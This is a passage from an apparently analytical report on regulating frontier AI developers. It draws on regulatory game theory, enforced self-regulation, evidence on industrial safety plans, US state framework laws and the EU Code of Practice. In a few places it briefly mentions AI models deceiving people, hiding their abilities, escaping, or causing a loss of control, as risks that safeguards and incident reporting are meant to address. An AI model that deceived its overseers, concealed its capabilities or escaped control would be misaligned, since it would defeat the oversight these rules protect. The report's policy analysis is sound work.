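Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict. So if they meet only once, the firm evades, the agency is strict, and the result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million. Both would have preferred 100 tons at $2 million. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, but both do worse when neither cooperates than when both do.

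The result can change if the firm and the agency expect to meet again. Suppose the agency plays *tit-for-tat*, meaning it starts out flexible and then copies whatever the firm did in the previous round. A firm that evades once saves $1 million, but the agency is strict in the next round, and the firm pays $4 million instead of $2 million to regain its trust. If the firm keeps evading, it pays $3 million instead of $2 million in every later round. On these figures, cooperation is cheaper for the firm as long as the chance of another round is above one-half.

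Frontier developers will deal with the same regulators for years, so they seem to pass this test easily, but the calculation holds only if the gain from evasion stays small. A developer might accept much stricter regulation afterwards if it thought one shortcut would put it permanently ahead of its competitors.

Tit-for-tat also suits people who are not calculating costs. Braithwaite watched nursing-home inspections and met managers who made expensive improvements without the threat of punishment, because they thought the improvements were right or because the law required them. Such people resent being treated as cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked on US price controls during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5%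 was credible.

Severe penalties work better in this account than in Tsebelis's inspection game, where a larger fine only led the state to audit less. An agency playing tit-for-tat follows a fixed policy instead of deciding each time whether a check is worth the money. The pyramid therefore depends on the same kind of commitment that would have made higher fines effective in Tsebelis's game, and an agency can abandon that commitment for the same reasons.

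### Tripartism as a guard against capture

The conditions that help an agency and a firm cooperate also help the firm capture the agency. In the Australian study, agencies tended to avoid prosecuting companies when they regulated few of them in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly, and hired many inspectors from the industry. This pattern could be a sign of trust or of capture. An agency for frontier AI would almost certainly regulate few companies, and it would need to hire their former employees. Rotating inspectors reduces the risk of capture but also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

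Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is *tripartism*, which makes a public-interest group the third party to regulation, alongside the firm and the agency. The group and all its members would see everything that the agency sees. The group would take part in negotiations between the firm and the agency, and it could sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the agency. The simplest example is a trade union whose safety representatives accompany the inspector around a factory, receive the report, and can go to court if the inspector fails to act on a serious fault.

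A firm might capture the group too. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the seat, and rival candidates to compete within each group, so that anyone who becomes too friendly with the firm risks losing the position. They also accept that legal rights are of little use to a group without money or expertise, and suggest that the state pay for technical advice.

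Tripartism would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for factories. Members of a factory union already work with the machines, whereas an outside group would need access to confidential details about a model, some of which could help a thief or a terrorist. Sharing these details with every member of the group, as Ayres and Braithwaite propose, would be reckless. A few vetted specialists could see them instead, but the public would then find it harder to tell whether those specialists had been captured by the firm.

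### Criticism of responsive regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite called their general approach *responsive regulation*, because the agency's reaction depends on how the firm behaves. Governments in many countries have adopted it. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) consider it a real advance on the old debate over whether to punish firms or persuade them, but they collect a long list of objections.

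For AI, the most important problem with gradual escalation is that an agency cannot always start with advice and work up to penalties when a failure could be catastrophic. The agency may also lack a severe penalty that it can credibly threaten to use. British courts often imposed fines too low to deter anyone, while other penalties, such as taking away a major utility's licence, were so drastic that nobody believed the threat. Pressure from competitors may also influence a company more than the regulator does.

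An agency cannot respond to behaviour it does not see. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement in seven areas for the British environment department. In one of these, fishing, inspectors could check only a small proportion of boats and landings and could not tell how much illegal fishing they missed. Responsibility was often split between several bodies, so a firm could be unsure whose warnings to take seriously. Both problems could affect frontier AI, since weak testing can miss a model's dangerous abilities and a developer may answer to several states as well as the federal government.

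Baldwin and Black also raise an objection of fairness, which they take from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. If punishment depends on how cooperative a firm is, a cooperative firm that does widespread harm may be punished lightly while an uncooperative one is punished heavily for a trivial breach. Critics of tripartism fear that the groups would become shadow regulators, argue over who represents the public, and stall decisions.

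Braithwaite has since adjusted the model. Baldwin and Black report that he still wants regulators to start by negotiating, but then to respond according to the kind of firm. Well-meaning firms would get more negotiation, calculating ones would face deterrent penalties, and incompetent or irrational ones could lose their licences. This answers part of the criticism, but the regulator has to work out which kind of firm it is facing, and a calculating firm has every reason to appear well-meaning.

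On fairness, the legal scholar Colin Scott argues in *The regulatory state and beyond* that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them. Firms could then predict how an agency would treat them, which would make the treatment less arbitrary but would not make it proportionate to the harm. Scott agrees that a regulator with nothing between a warning and the loss of a licence has a "broken pyramid", and treats this as a fault that legislatures can fix. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, for instance, put compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments between a warning and prosecution.

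None of this fully answers the objection about catastrophes. Escalation works for a late report or a badly run test, because the agency still has time to try a stronger measure. If a developer were about to release a dangerous model without the safeguards in its approved rules, the agency would need the power to stop the release at once.

### State laws on frontier AI frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside assessors. New York's RAISE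 Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have made it similar to California's law. The table compares the California and New York laws with Braithwaite's model.

| | Braithwaite's model | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules?** | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| **Does anyone approve them?** | Yes, a public agency | No | No |
| **May the firm weaken them alone?** | No, it needs fresh approval | Yes, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms |
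| **Who checks compliance?** | An internal group, which the state audits | Mainly the firm, which sends reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly the firm, which reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **What is the penalty for a breach?** | Criminal prosecution, with prison possible | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

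Both laws have firms write rules and the state enforce them, but leave out the approval step that Braithwaite put in between. The closest parallel in his article is an American rule on oil spills. Companies that stored oil had to write a prevention plan and could pay $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if there was a spill. An independent profession still had some part in checking the plan, because an engineer had to certify that it followed good practice.

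*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises state framework laws in general, which would include Illinois's SB 315, because they do not guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate. The proposal distinguishes between whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for failing to follow its framework, but not for having an inadequate one.

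This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company risks a penalty each time it falls short of its framework, so a vague framework is safer for it than a demanding one. A company could also withdraw a promise without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Having to explain the change in public restrains companies somewhat, particularly those that market themselves on safety, but needing an agency's approval would restrain them much more.

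The penalties are also small. For a developer just above California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is far less. Fines for several violations could add up, and the bad publicity might cost more than the fines. But neither law has the upper part of the pyramid, because developers do not need a licence that the state could suspend. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria that it has not specified. If that is right, American developers face modest state fines and a drastic federal sanction, with very little in between and no clear way of knowing what would trigger the federal sanction.

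ARI would bring federal law closer to Braithwaite's model. A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and review them periodically, but could not let the level of safety fall. Government examiners would judge whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, and the government could never delegate the judgment of adequacy. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, and would have to ask a court to extend the halt. Braithwaite relied more on company inspectors and wanted standards to vary between firms. Since severe AI risks fall mostly on people outside the firm, a common minimum seems the safer choice, provided the regulator knows enough to set it.

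### Whether each side could still wait for the other

Braithwaite's model gives each task to a particular party, but the firm and the agency could still defer to each other if the firm treated approval as proof of safety while the agency assumed that the firm knew best. Airlines already wrote their own procedures for new routes and submitted them for approval when an Air New Zealand plane with 257 people on board crashed in Antarctica in 1979. Braithwaite partly blamed the authorities' failure to give such an unusual route special scrutiny. Under SB 53, by contrast, no public body has the job of deciding whether a framework is adequate, so the state can leave that judgment to the developer, who can truthfully claim to have obeyed the law.

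Outsiders could learn a fair amount about a company's rules and compliance under either system. Braithwaite wanted a public register of company rules, and he would have made it a crime for a compliance director not to tell the agency when managers ignored their own experts. California requires developers to publish their frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about following them. The law also protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise it internally, but staff don't have to report it.

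Under Braithwaite's model, both the firm and the compliance director can be prosecuted, whereas under SB 53 the only penalty is a fine on the firm. Neither system directly penalises officials who approve bad rules or stop checking. Tripartism would help because a public-interest group could expose an inactive agency and take the firm to court itself. Under SB 53, by contrast, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

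## What happened where firms had to write their own safety plans

Decades before California asked AI developers for safety frameworks, American states asked factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. Researchers have since found that, on the whole, those factories polluted less, though the reductions were modest and seem to have depended on inspectors as well as planning. There is much less evidence that written plans prevent rare disasters.

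### When a written plan suits the risk

A government can tell companies which equipment to install, limit the harm they cause, or require them to make their own plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that planning suits industries in which firms vary too much for one technology to fit them all and officials cannot easily measure the result. In food safety, one of the paper's case studies, inspectors cannot see bacteria in meat, so American regulators require meat plants to work out for themselves where contamination could occur and how to control it.

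Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that chemical accidents often come from interactions inside an organisation that no equipment rule would address. Two federal agencies therefore require sites that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to assess their own risks and write procedures to prevent accidents.

Frontier AI appears to fit these conditions well, since developers' methods keep changing and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. But planning rules are demanding for the state. Coglianese and Lazer found that these rules entangle government and industry far more than other kinds of regulation do, because officials must get involved at several stages of production and people disagree about what good management is.

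Officials who choose planning because they cannot measure the result will also have trouble finding out whether the planning worked. The best studies are about pollution, which is easier to measure than most of the risks that planning is supposed to suit.

### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

In the early 1990s, fourteen states passed laws that required industrial plants to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, for example, tried to reduce risk by making managers write plans, rather than by setting emissions limits or prescribing control equipment.

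Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants under laws that required planning with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. The plants that had to plan made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, by creating less of it. In related work that Coglianese and Nash summarise, she estimated that plants required to plan cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

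Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced releases by 11.5% to 12.4%. A related paper, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and uses the programmes' different start dates to separate their effects from the general trend.

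These are respectable results for laws that did not require any plant to pollute less, but they are less certain than the sample sizes suggest. States chose whether to pass the laws, and those that did may have been pressing their factories in other ways too. The plants also reported their own releases, so a plant could improve its record by reporting less without releasing less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

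A planning requirement may change what a company does even if the company can ignore its own plan. Coglianese and Nash suggest that looking for improvements takes time and money, so a manager may never look for a process that is both cleaner and cheaper if the likely saving doesn't justify the search. Once the law requires the search, the manager will probably adopt whatever saves money.

This explanation also suggests where planning will fail. Many participants at the Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised thought that the biggest environmental improvements needed heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would bring about either. An AI developer that has to look for weaknesses will presumably fix the ones that are cheap to fix. Holding back a profitable model is expensive, and a planning rule gives the developer no new reason to do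 it.

Three other studies from the conference had more mixed results:

- Richard Andrews and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 manufacturing sites. Those that had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer insisted on it reported more progress on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than sites without a system. On other measures there was no significant difference, and the managers were grading themselves.
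- Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers. Around 300 firms joined and could show large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements came before the programme started in 1998.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson examined a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. The water did become much cleaner. They gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement actions that followed once the government had set its goal.

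Coglianese and Nash concluded that governments should use management-based strategies more, but should not rely mainly on them to protect the environment because their results were too small and unreliable.

### Which companies keep their promises

The Charles River study raises the question of how much a company's own efforts depend on the state's. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested this with American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves, under a federal policy that lowered penalties for companies that found and disclosed their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities followed through.

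Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. In the mutual deferral game, which had one check and two possible checkers, a firm that expected the state to act did nothing. Here the firms did more when the state was active, presumably because inspectors were checking the firms' work rather than doing it for them. The finding about competitors also gives some support to Anthropic's argument that a company's willingness to act depends on what its rivals have to do.

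Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel see this as a sign that threats can undermine a company's own motivation. Another possibility is that a company already facing punishment will promise anything. Either way, the promises in the White House Accord deserve some caution, since companies made them after a run of safety failures. But voluntary promises can fail too. Anthropic's voluntary pledge to pause lasted less than three years.

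The facilities with the worst records were the least likely to police themselves as they had promised, so self-policing was least effective at the facilities where the public most needed it. Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace ordinary deterrence.

Perhaps good companies write good plans and would have behaved well without them. Robert Kagan and his colleagues sorted pulp and paper mills in four countries by management style, from "true believers" who went beyond the law to "environmental laggards" who resisted even basic duties. Mills with committed, systematic managers did better. A legislature can't decide whether to require plans from that finding alone, because it can order a company to adopt a system but can't make the company care about it. The conference participants did not settle whether systems or attitudes mattered more, and one called the formal system an "epiphenomenon",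 a by-product of whatever caused the improvement.

Small firms have a different problem. *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp, 2005) examined British food businesses whose owners had to identify and control the hazards in their own kitchens. Many owners instead waited for an inspector to tell them what was wrong, and thought they were complying as long as they had done what the inspector last asked.

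This is close to a pure case of mutual deferral, in which the law gave the analysis to the business, which left it to the state. *A Reflection on the Current Local Authority Led Regulation Model* cites similar evidence that small and medium-sized firms are poor at noticing their own environmental violations and rely on the regulator to point them out. It also cites evidence that accident rates improve when focused rules oblige even small firms to have formal systems, so it may be better to simplify small firms' duties than to remove them.

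Frontier developers have the staff and expertise that a café owner lacks. They are also less able to wait for instructions from an inspector, who usually knows less about the hazards than they do. The greater danger is that they will analyse a risk and then decide it is acceptable, with no one able to contradict them.

### Responsible Care, a programme without the state

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when there is no public backstop, meaning no state power to step in when private regulation fails. The American industry adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers, but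 the programme does not prescribe any technology or level of performance.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other American chemical firms from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They found no sign that joining made a firm improve faster. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, after accounting for size and line of business. They blamed the lack of explicit penalties, which let a firm join, enjoy the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

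The comparison is difficult because firms chose whether to join, and dirtier ones had more reason to do so. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two papers in 2013. They found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%, but seemed to reduce accidents by roughly two-thirds.

If both results are right, an industry that polices itself may be better at preventing accidents than at cutting routine pollution, possibly because a large accident frightens the public about every company in the industry, as Bhopal did, while slow progress on emissions attracts little notice. That would be mildly good news for AI, where developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster that brings harsh regulation on all of them. But the evidence comes from only one programme, and the accidents were far smaller than those frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

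By the time of the Harvard conference, the trade association had tightened its rules to require members to have their management systems verified by outsiders. This at least answered the complaint that nobody outside the firm was checking.

### Good paperwork without safer conduct

Outside verification does not help much if the verifier only looks at documents. *Regulating Aged Care* (John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) describes this problem in nursing homes as *regulatory ritualism*, in which people follow the procedures that are supposed to achieve a goal but lose sight of the goal. A home that an inspector criticises for neglecting residents might write a new policy, hold a training session and file the attendance sheet, which puts its records in order but may not improve the residents' care.

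Staff can fall into ritualism without lying, because they may sincerely believe that following the procedure is what keeps people safe, particularly if inspectors treat it that way. Ritualism also suits officials, who can count documents much more easily than they can judge how careful a firm is. The firm and the regulator can then both be busy while each relies on the other to notice whether anyone is safer.

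It also costs money that firms could have spent on something useful. One participant at the Harvard conference guessed that paperwork for the federal rule on chemical accidents took managers nearly 100,000 hours a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Others worried that some firms would "go through the motions" and set up management systems that made little difference to the environment.

### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

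On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, and gas escaped. The platform had a written permit system for this kind of situation, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff routinely departed from it. An inspector had visited the month before the explosion, but Cullen found that government inspections were too superficial to reveal the problem.

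Cullen's report in 1990 led Britain to require a *safety case* for every offshore installation. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It cannot operate the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, accepts the safety case, and it commits an offence if it departs from the procedures the case sets out. This is about as close as any large industry has come to Braithwaite's model.

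Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, and reported oil and gas leaks fell after the 1990s. It is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed, because operators also changed many other things after the disaster, including equipment and training. Every British platform came under the new law, so there is no group without safety cases to compare them with.

The years without such a disaster are, on their own, weak evidence that safety cases reduced the risk. If the chance of a disaster was 2% a year before the reform and safety cases halved it, there would be a 74% chance of going thirty years without one. If safety cases had no effect, the chance would still be 55%.

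There is some direct evidence that a platform with an accepted safety case can still be in poor condition. Between 2004 and 2007, the Health and Safety Executive inspected about a hundred installations and found badly maintained safety-critical equipment on many of them.

The military had a worse experience with safety cases. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, an outside adviser, had endorsed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work was a paper exercise. Many hazards were still unresolved, and QinetiQ had not properly checked the work. Each of the three organisations took comfort from the others' involvement, and everyone assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

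Neither example shows that safety cases are a bad idea. An operator that has to argue in writing that its platform is safe may well discover that it isn't. But someone has to check the argument for mistakes and then inspect the equipment.

### Whether AI developers follow their own rules

Researchers have found it easier to judge what AI companies publish than what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The average score was a little over half the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average for this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

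Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and a careful company might say little about its security, so a zero in that study does not mean that a company left its models unprotected. The scores are best read as a measure of how much outsiders can verify, which was almost nothing on security.

A framework can also be weak even if the developer follows it perfectly. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are debatable, since AI safety frameworks are new and nuclear engineers have had decades to refine theirs, but scores this low make compliance less impressive.

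The clearest failures have been documents published late. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the document describing its safety testing, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Outsiders can easily see when a document is late, but they rarely have the access needed to find out whether a developer tested its model properly.

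SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

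The dispute shows the problem with rules that nobody approves in advance. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and released the model before anyone outside the company could object. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an agency reviewing the framework could have asked what the sentence meant before the release, when answering would have been much easier for OpenAI.

### How far a chemical plant resembles a frontier developer

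The pollution studies were possible because plants release chemicals all the time and report the amounts. Bennear could compare tens of thousands of plants, some under planning laws and some not. Even accidents in the chemical industry are common enough to study. Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 of them at more than 15,000 facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all affected accident rates.

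Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, most of which adopted safety frameworks within a year or two of each other. A catastrophe may happen once or never. No statistical method will be able to estimate the frameworks' effect from so little data, and a developer with a careless framework could reasonably appear to be doing well after years without a disaster.

The incentives also differ. A plant that uses less of a toxic chemical often saves money on buying and disposing of it, so managers who find such an improvement have a reason to keep it. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, because customers want models that follow instructions, but delaying a release to protect strangers from a small chance of catastrophe usually does not. The gains in Bennear's study are therefore probably a poor guide to what planning alone would achieve for the most severe risks.

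Regulators could measure events that happen more often than catastrophes, such as safeguards failing in testing, attempted thefts of model weights, or models exceeding their permissions. Offshore oil and gas regulators track gas leaks for the same reason. But the choice of measure matters, because the rate of slips and falls on a drilling rig is a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, managers were visiting partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to cost anyone a day's work.

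## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has a detailed code that covers how a frontier developer should assess its models, when it should hold one back and how quickly it should report an accident, whereas California lets the developer decide most of what goes into its safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must obey the AI Act of 2024, the law behind it.

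### From the law to the code

The Act's main duties for these companies are in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. As Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains, developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

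Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 leaves these details to a code of practice, which the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, had to help bring about. As passed in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to consider that the Commission's rules might be worse.

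The AI Office chose independent experts to write the code. The chairs of the groups that wrote the Safety and Security chapter were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One of their six vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had helped write *From Principles to Rules*. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including AI developers, academics, campaign groups and national authorities. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate.

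Industry had many chances to comment on the code but did not write it. Developers play a larger part in writing the rules afterwards, because the code requires each of them to write its own framework.

### What a developer promises

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments, which apply only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

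The developer first writes its framework, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has such a model and at least two weeks before release. The framework explains when the developer will test a model during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable, and who in the company is responsible. It also includes a forecast of when the developer's models will become more dangerous than any it has built so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days but, unlike Braithwaite's agency, does not have to approve it.

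The developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a word such as "moderate".

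The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", so the standard can rise as the science improves without anyone rewriting the code. This also gives companies room to dispute what counts as state of the art, since most of the experts work for them.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must divide each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities. For biological weapons, a developer might define one tier for a model that can explain textbook biology, a second for one that can solve a trained biologist's laboratory problems, and a third for one that can guide a novice through the whole process. It might accept the second tier if it filters the model's answers, and rule out the third. A company willing to take more risk might accept the third with better filters. The code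 permits either choice if the company justifies it and leaves a safety margin, for example in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities.

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to fix it in advance. A signatory can still revise its framework when it thinks a change is appropriate. It has to record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, but it does not have to wait for a reply. CSET therefore slightly overstates the constraint when it says developers can't relax their level of acceptable risk to suit a launch.

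The developer can choose its safeguards, provided that they withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. It must also name the attackers its security measures are meant to stop, which must include its own staff and outsiders who do not work for a government. It must include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack. A model that is less capable than one already free to download is exempt from the security requirements, because a thief would gain little from it.

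Before releasing a model, the developer writes a model report arguing that the risks are acceptable. The report must describe the conditions under which that argument would fail, give the test results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, and outline how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

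The AI Office gets the report by the day of release. The developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it has provided an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Officials may therefore not read the argument that a model is safe until the public is already using it.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

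The code recommends a specific division of responsibility within the company. A board committee oversees the risks, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing them, and another executive without such a commercial role monitors that work. An internal auditor checks the whole system. This resembles the arrangement in the White House Accord, except that under the code the results also go to a regulator.

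| | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Four that every signatory must assess | Which others matter for its model |
| **Testing** | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests | Which tests to run |
| **Acceptable risk** | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and no release above the limit | Where the limit lies |
| **Safeguards** | They must withstand deliberate attacks | Which ones to use |
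| **Outside testing** | Evaluators take part, with two exceptions | Which evaluators |
| **Reporting** | Contents and deadlines | What to leave out of the public summary |

The row on acceptable risk is the most important. The democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark describe remains, because a company still decides how much danger the public should bear. The AI Office could object that the company's limit breaches Article 55, but the Act sets no numerical limit to compare it with.

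### Reporting accidents

The code is least flexible about serious incidents. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved, or of having good reason to suspect it:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
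| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to withhold reports.

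The weakness of the deadline is that it starts only when a company discovers an incident, and a company that monitors its models poorly will discover incidents late. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police reports, the news and social media, and to tell users and other companies how to report them.

### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Under the Act, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce to help signatories apply the code consistently. The taskforce should settle some ambiguities before they turn into disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework in California. It also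 brings the same few companies and officials together repeatedly, which makes both cooperation and regulatory capture easier.

Signing the code does not give a provider a full safe harbour. Samwald and colleagues write that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself either, so to fine a signatory, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had broken the Act.

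Companies that do not sign must show by other adequate means that they meet the same duties. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The code is likely to influence even companies that reject it, because officials will use it as the standard of comparison.

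Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 by September, not counting xAI. Eight small companies had disappeared from the list and one had joined, but no frontier developer had left. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must show in other ways that it meets the copyright and transparency duties.

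Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. None of the leading Chinese developers had joined by September 2026.

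### The precedent of the disinformation code

The EU had already tried a voluntary code for technology companies. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others agreed to a Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised to reveal who paid for political advertisements, close fake accounts and stop advertising money from reaching websites that spread falsehoods. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the platforms applied the code unevenly and that there were no good indicators for judging whether it worked.

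The companies and the Commission strengthened the code in 2022, the same year the EU passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

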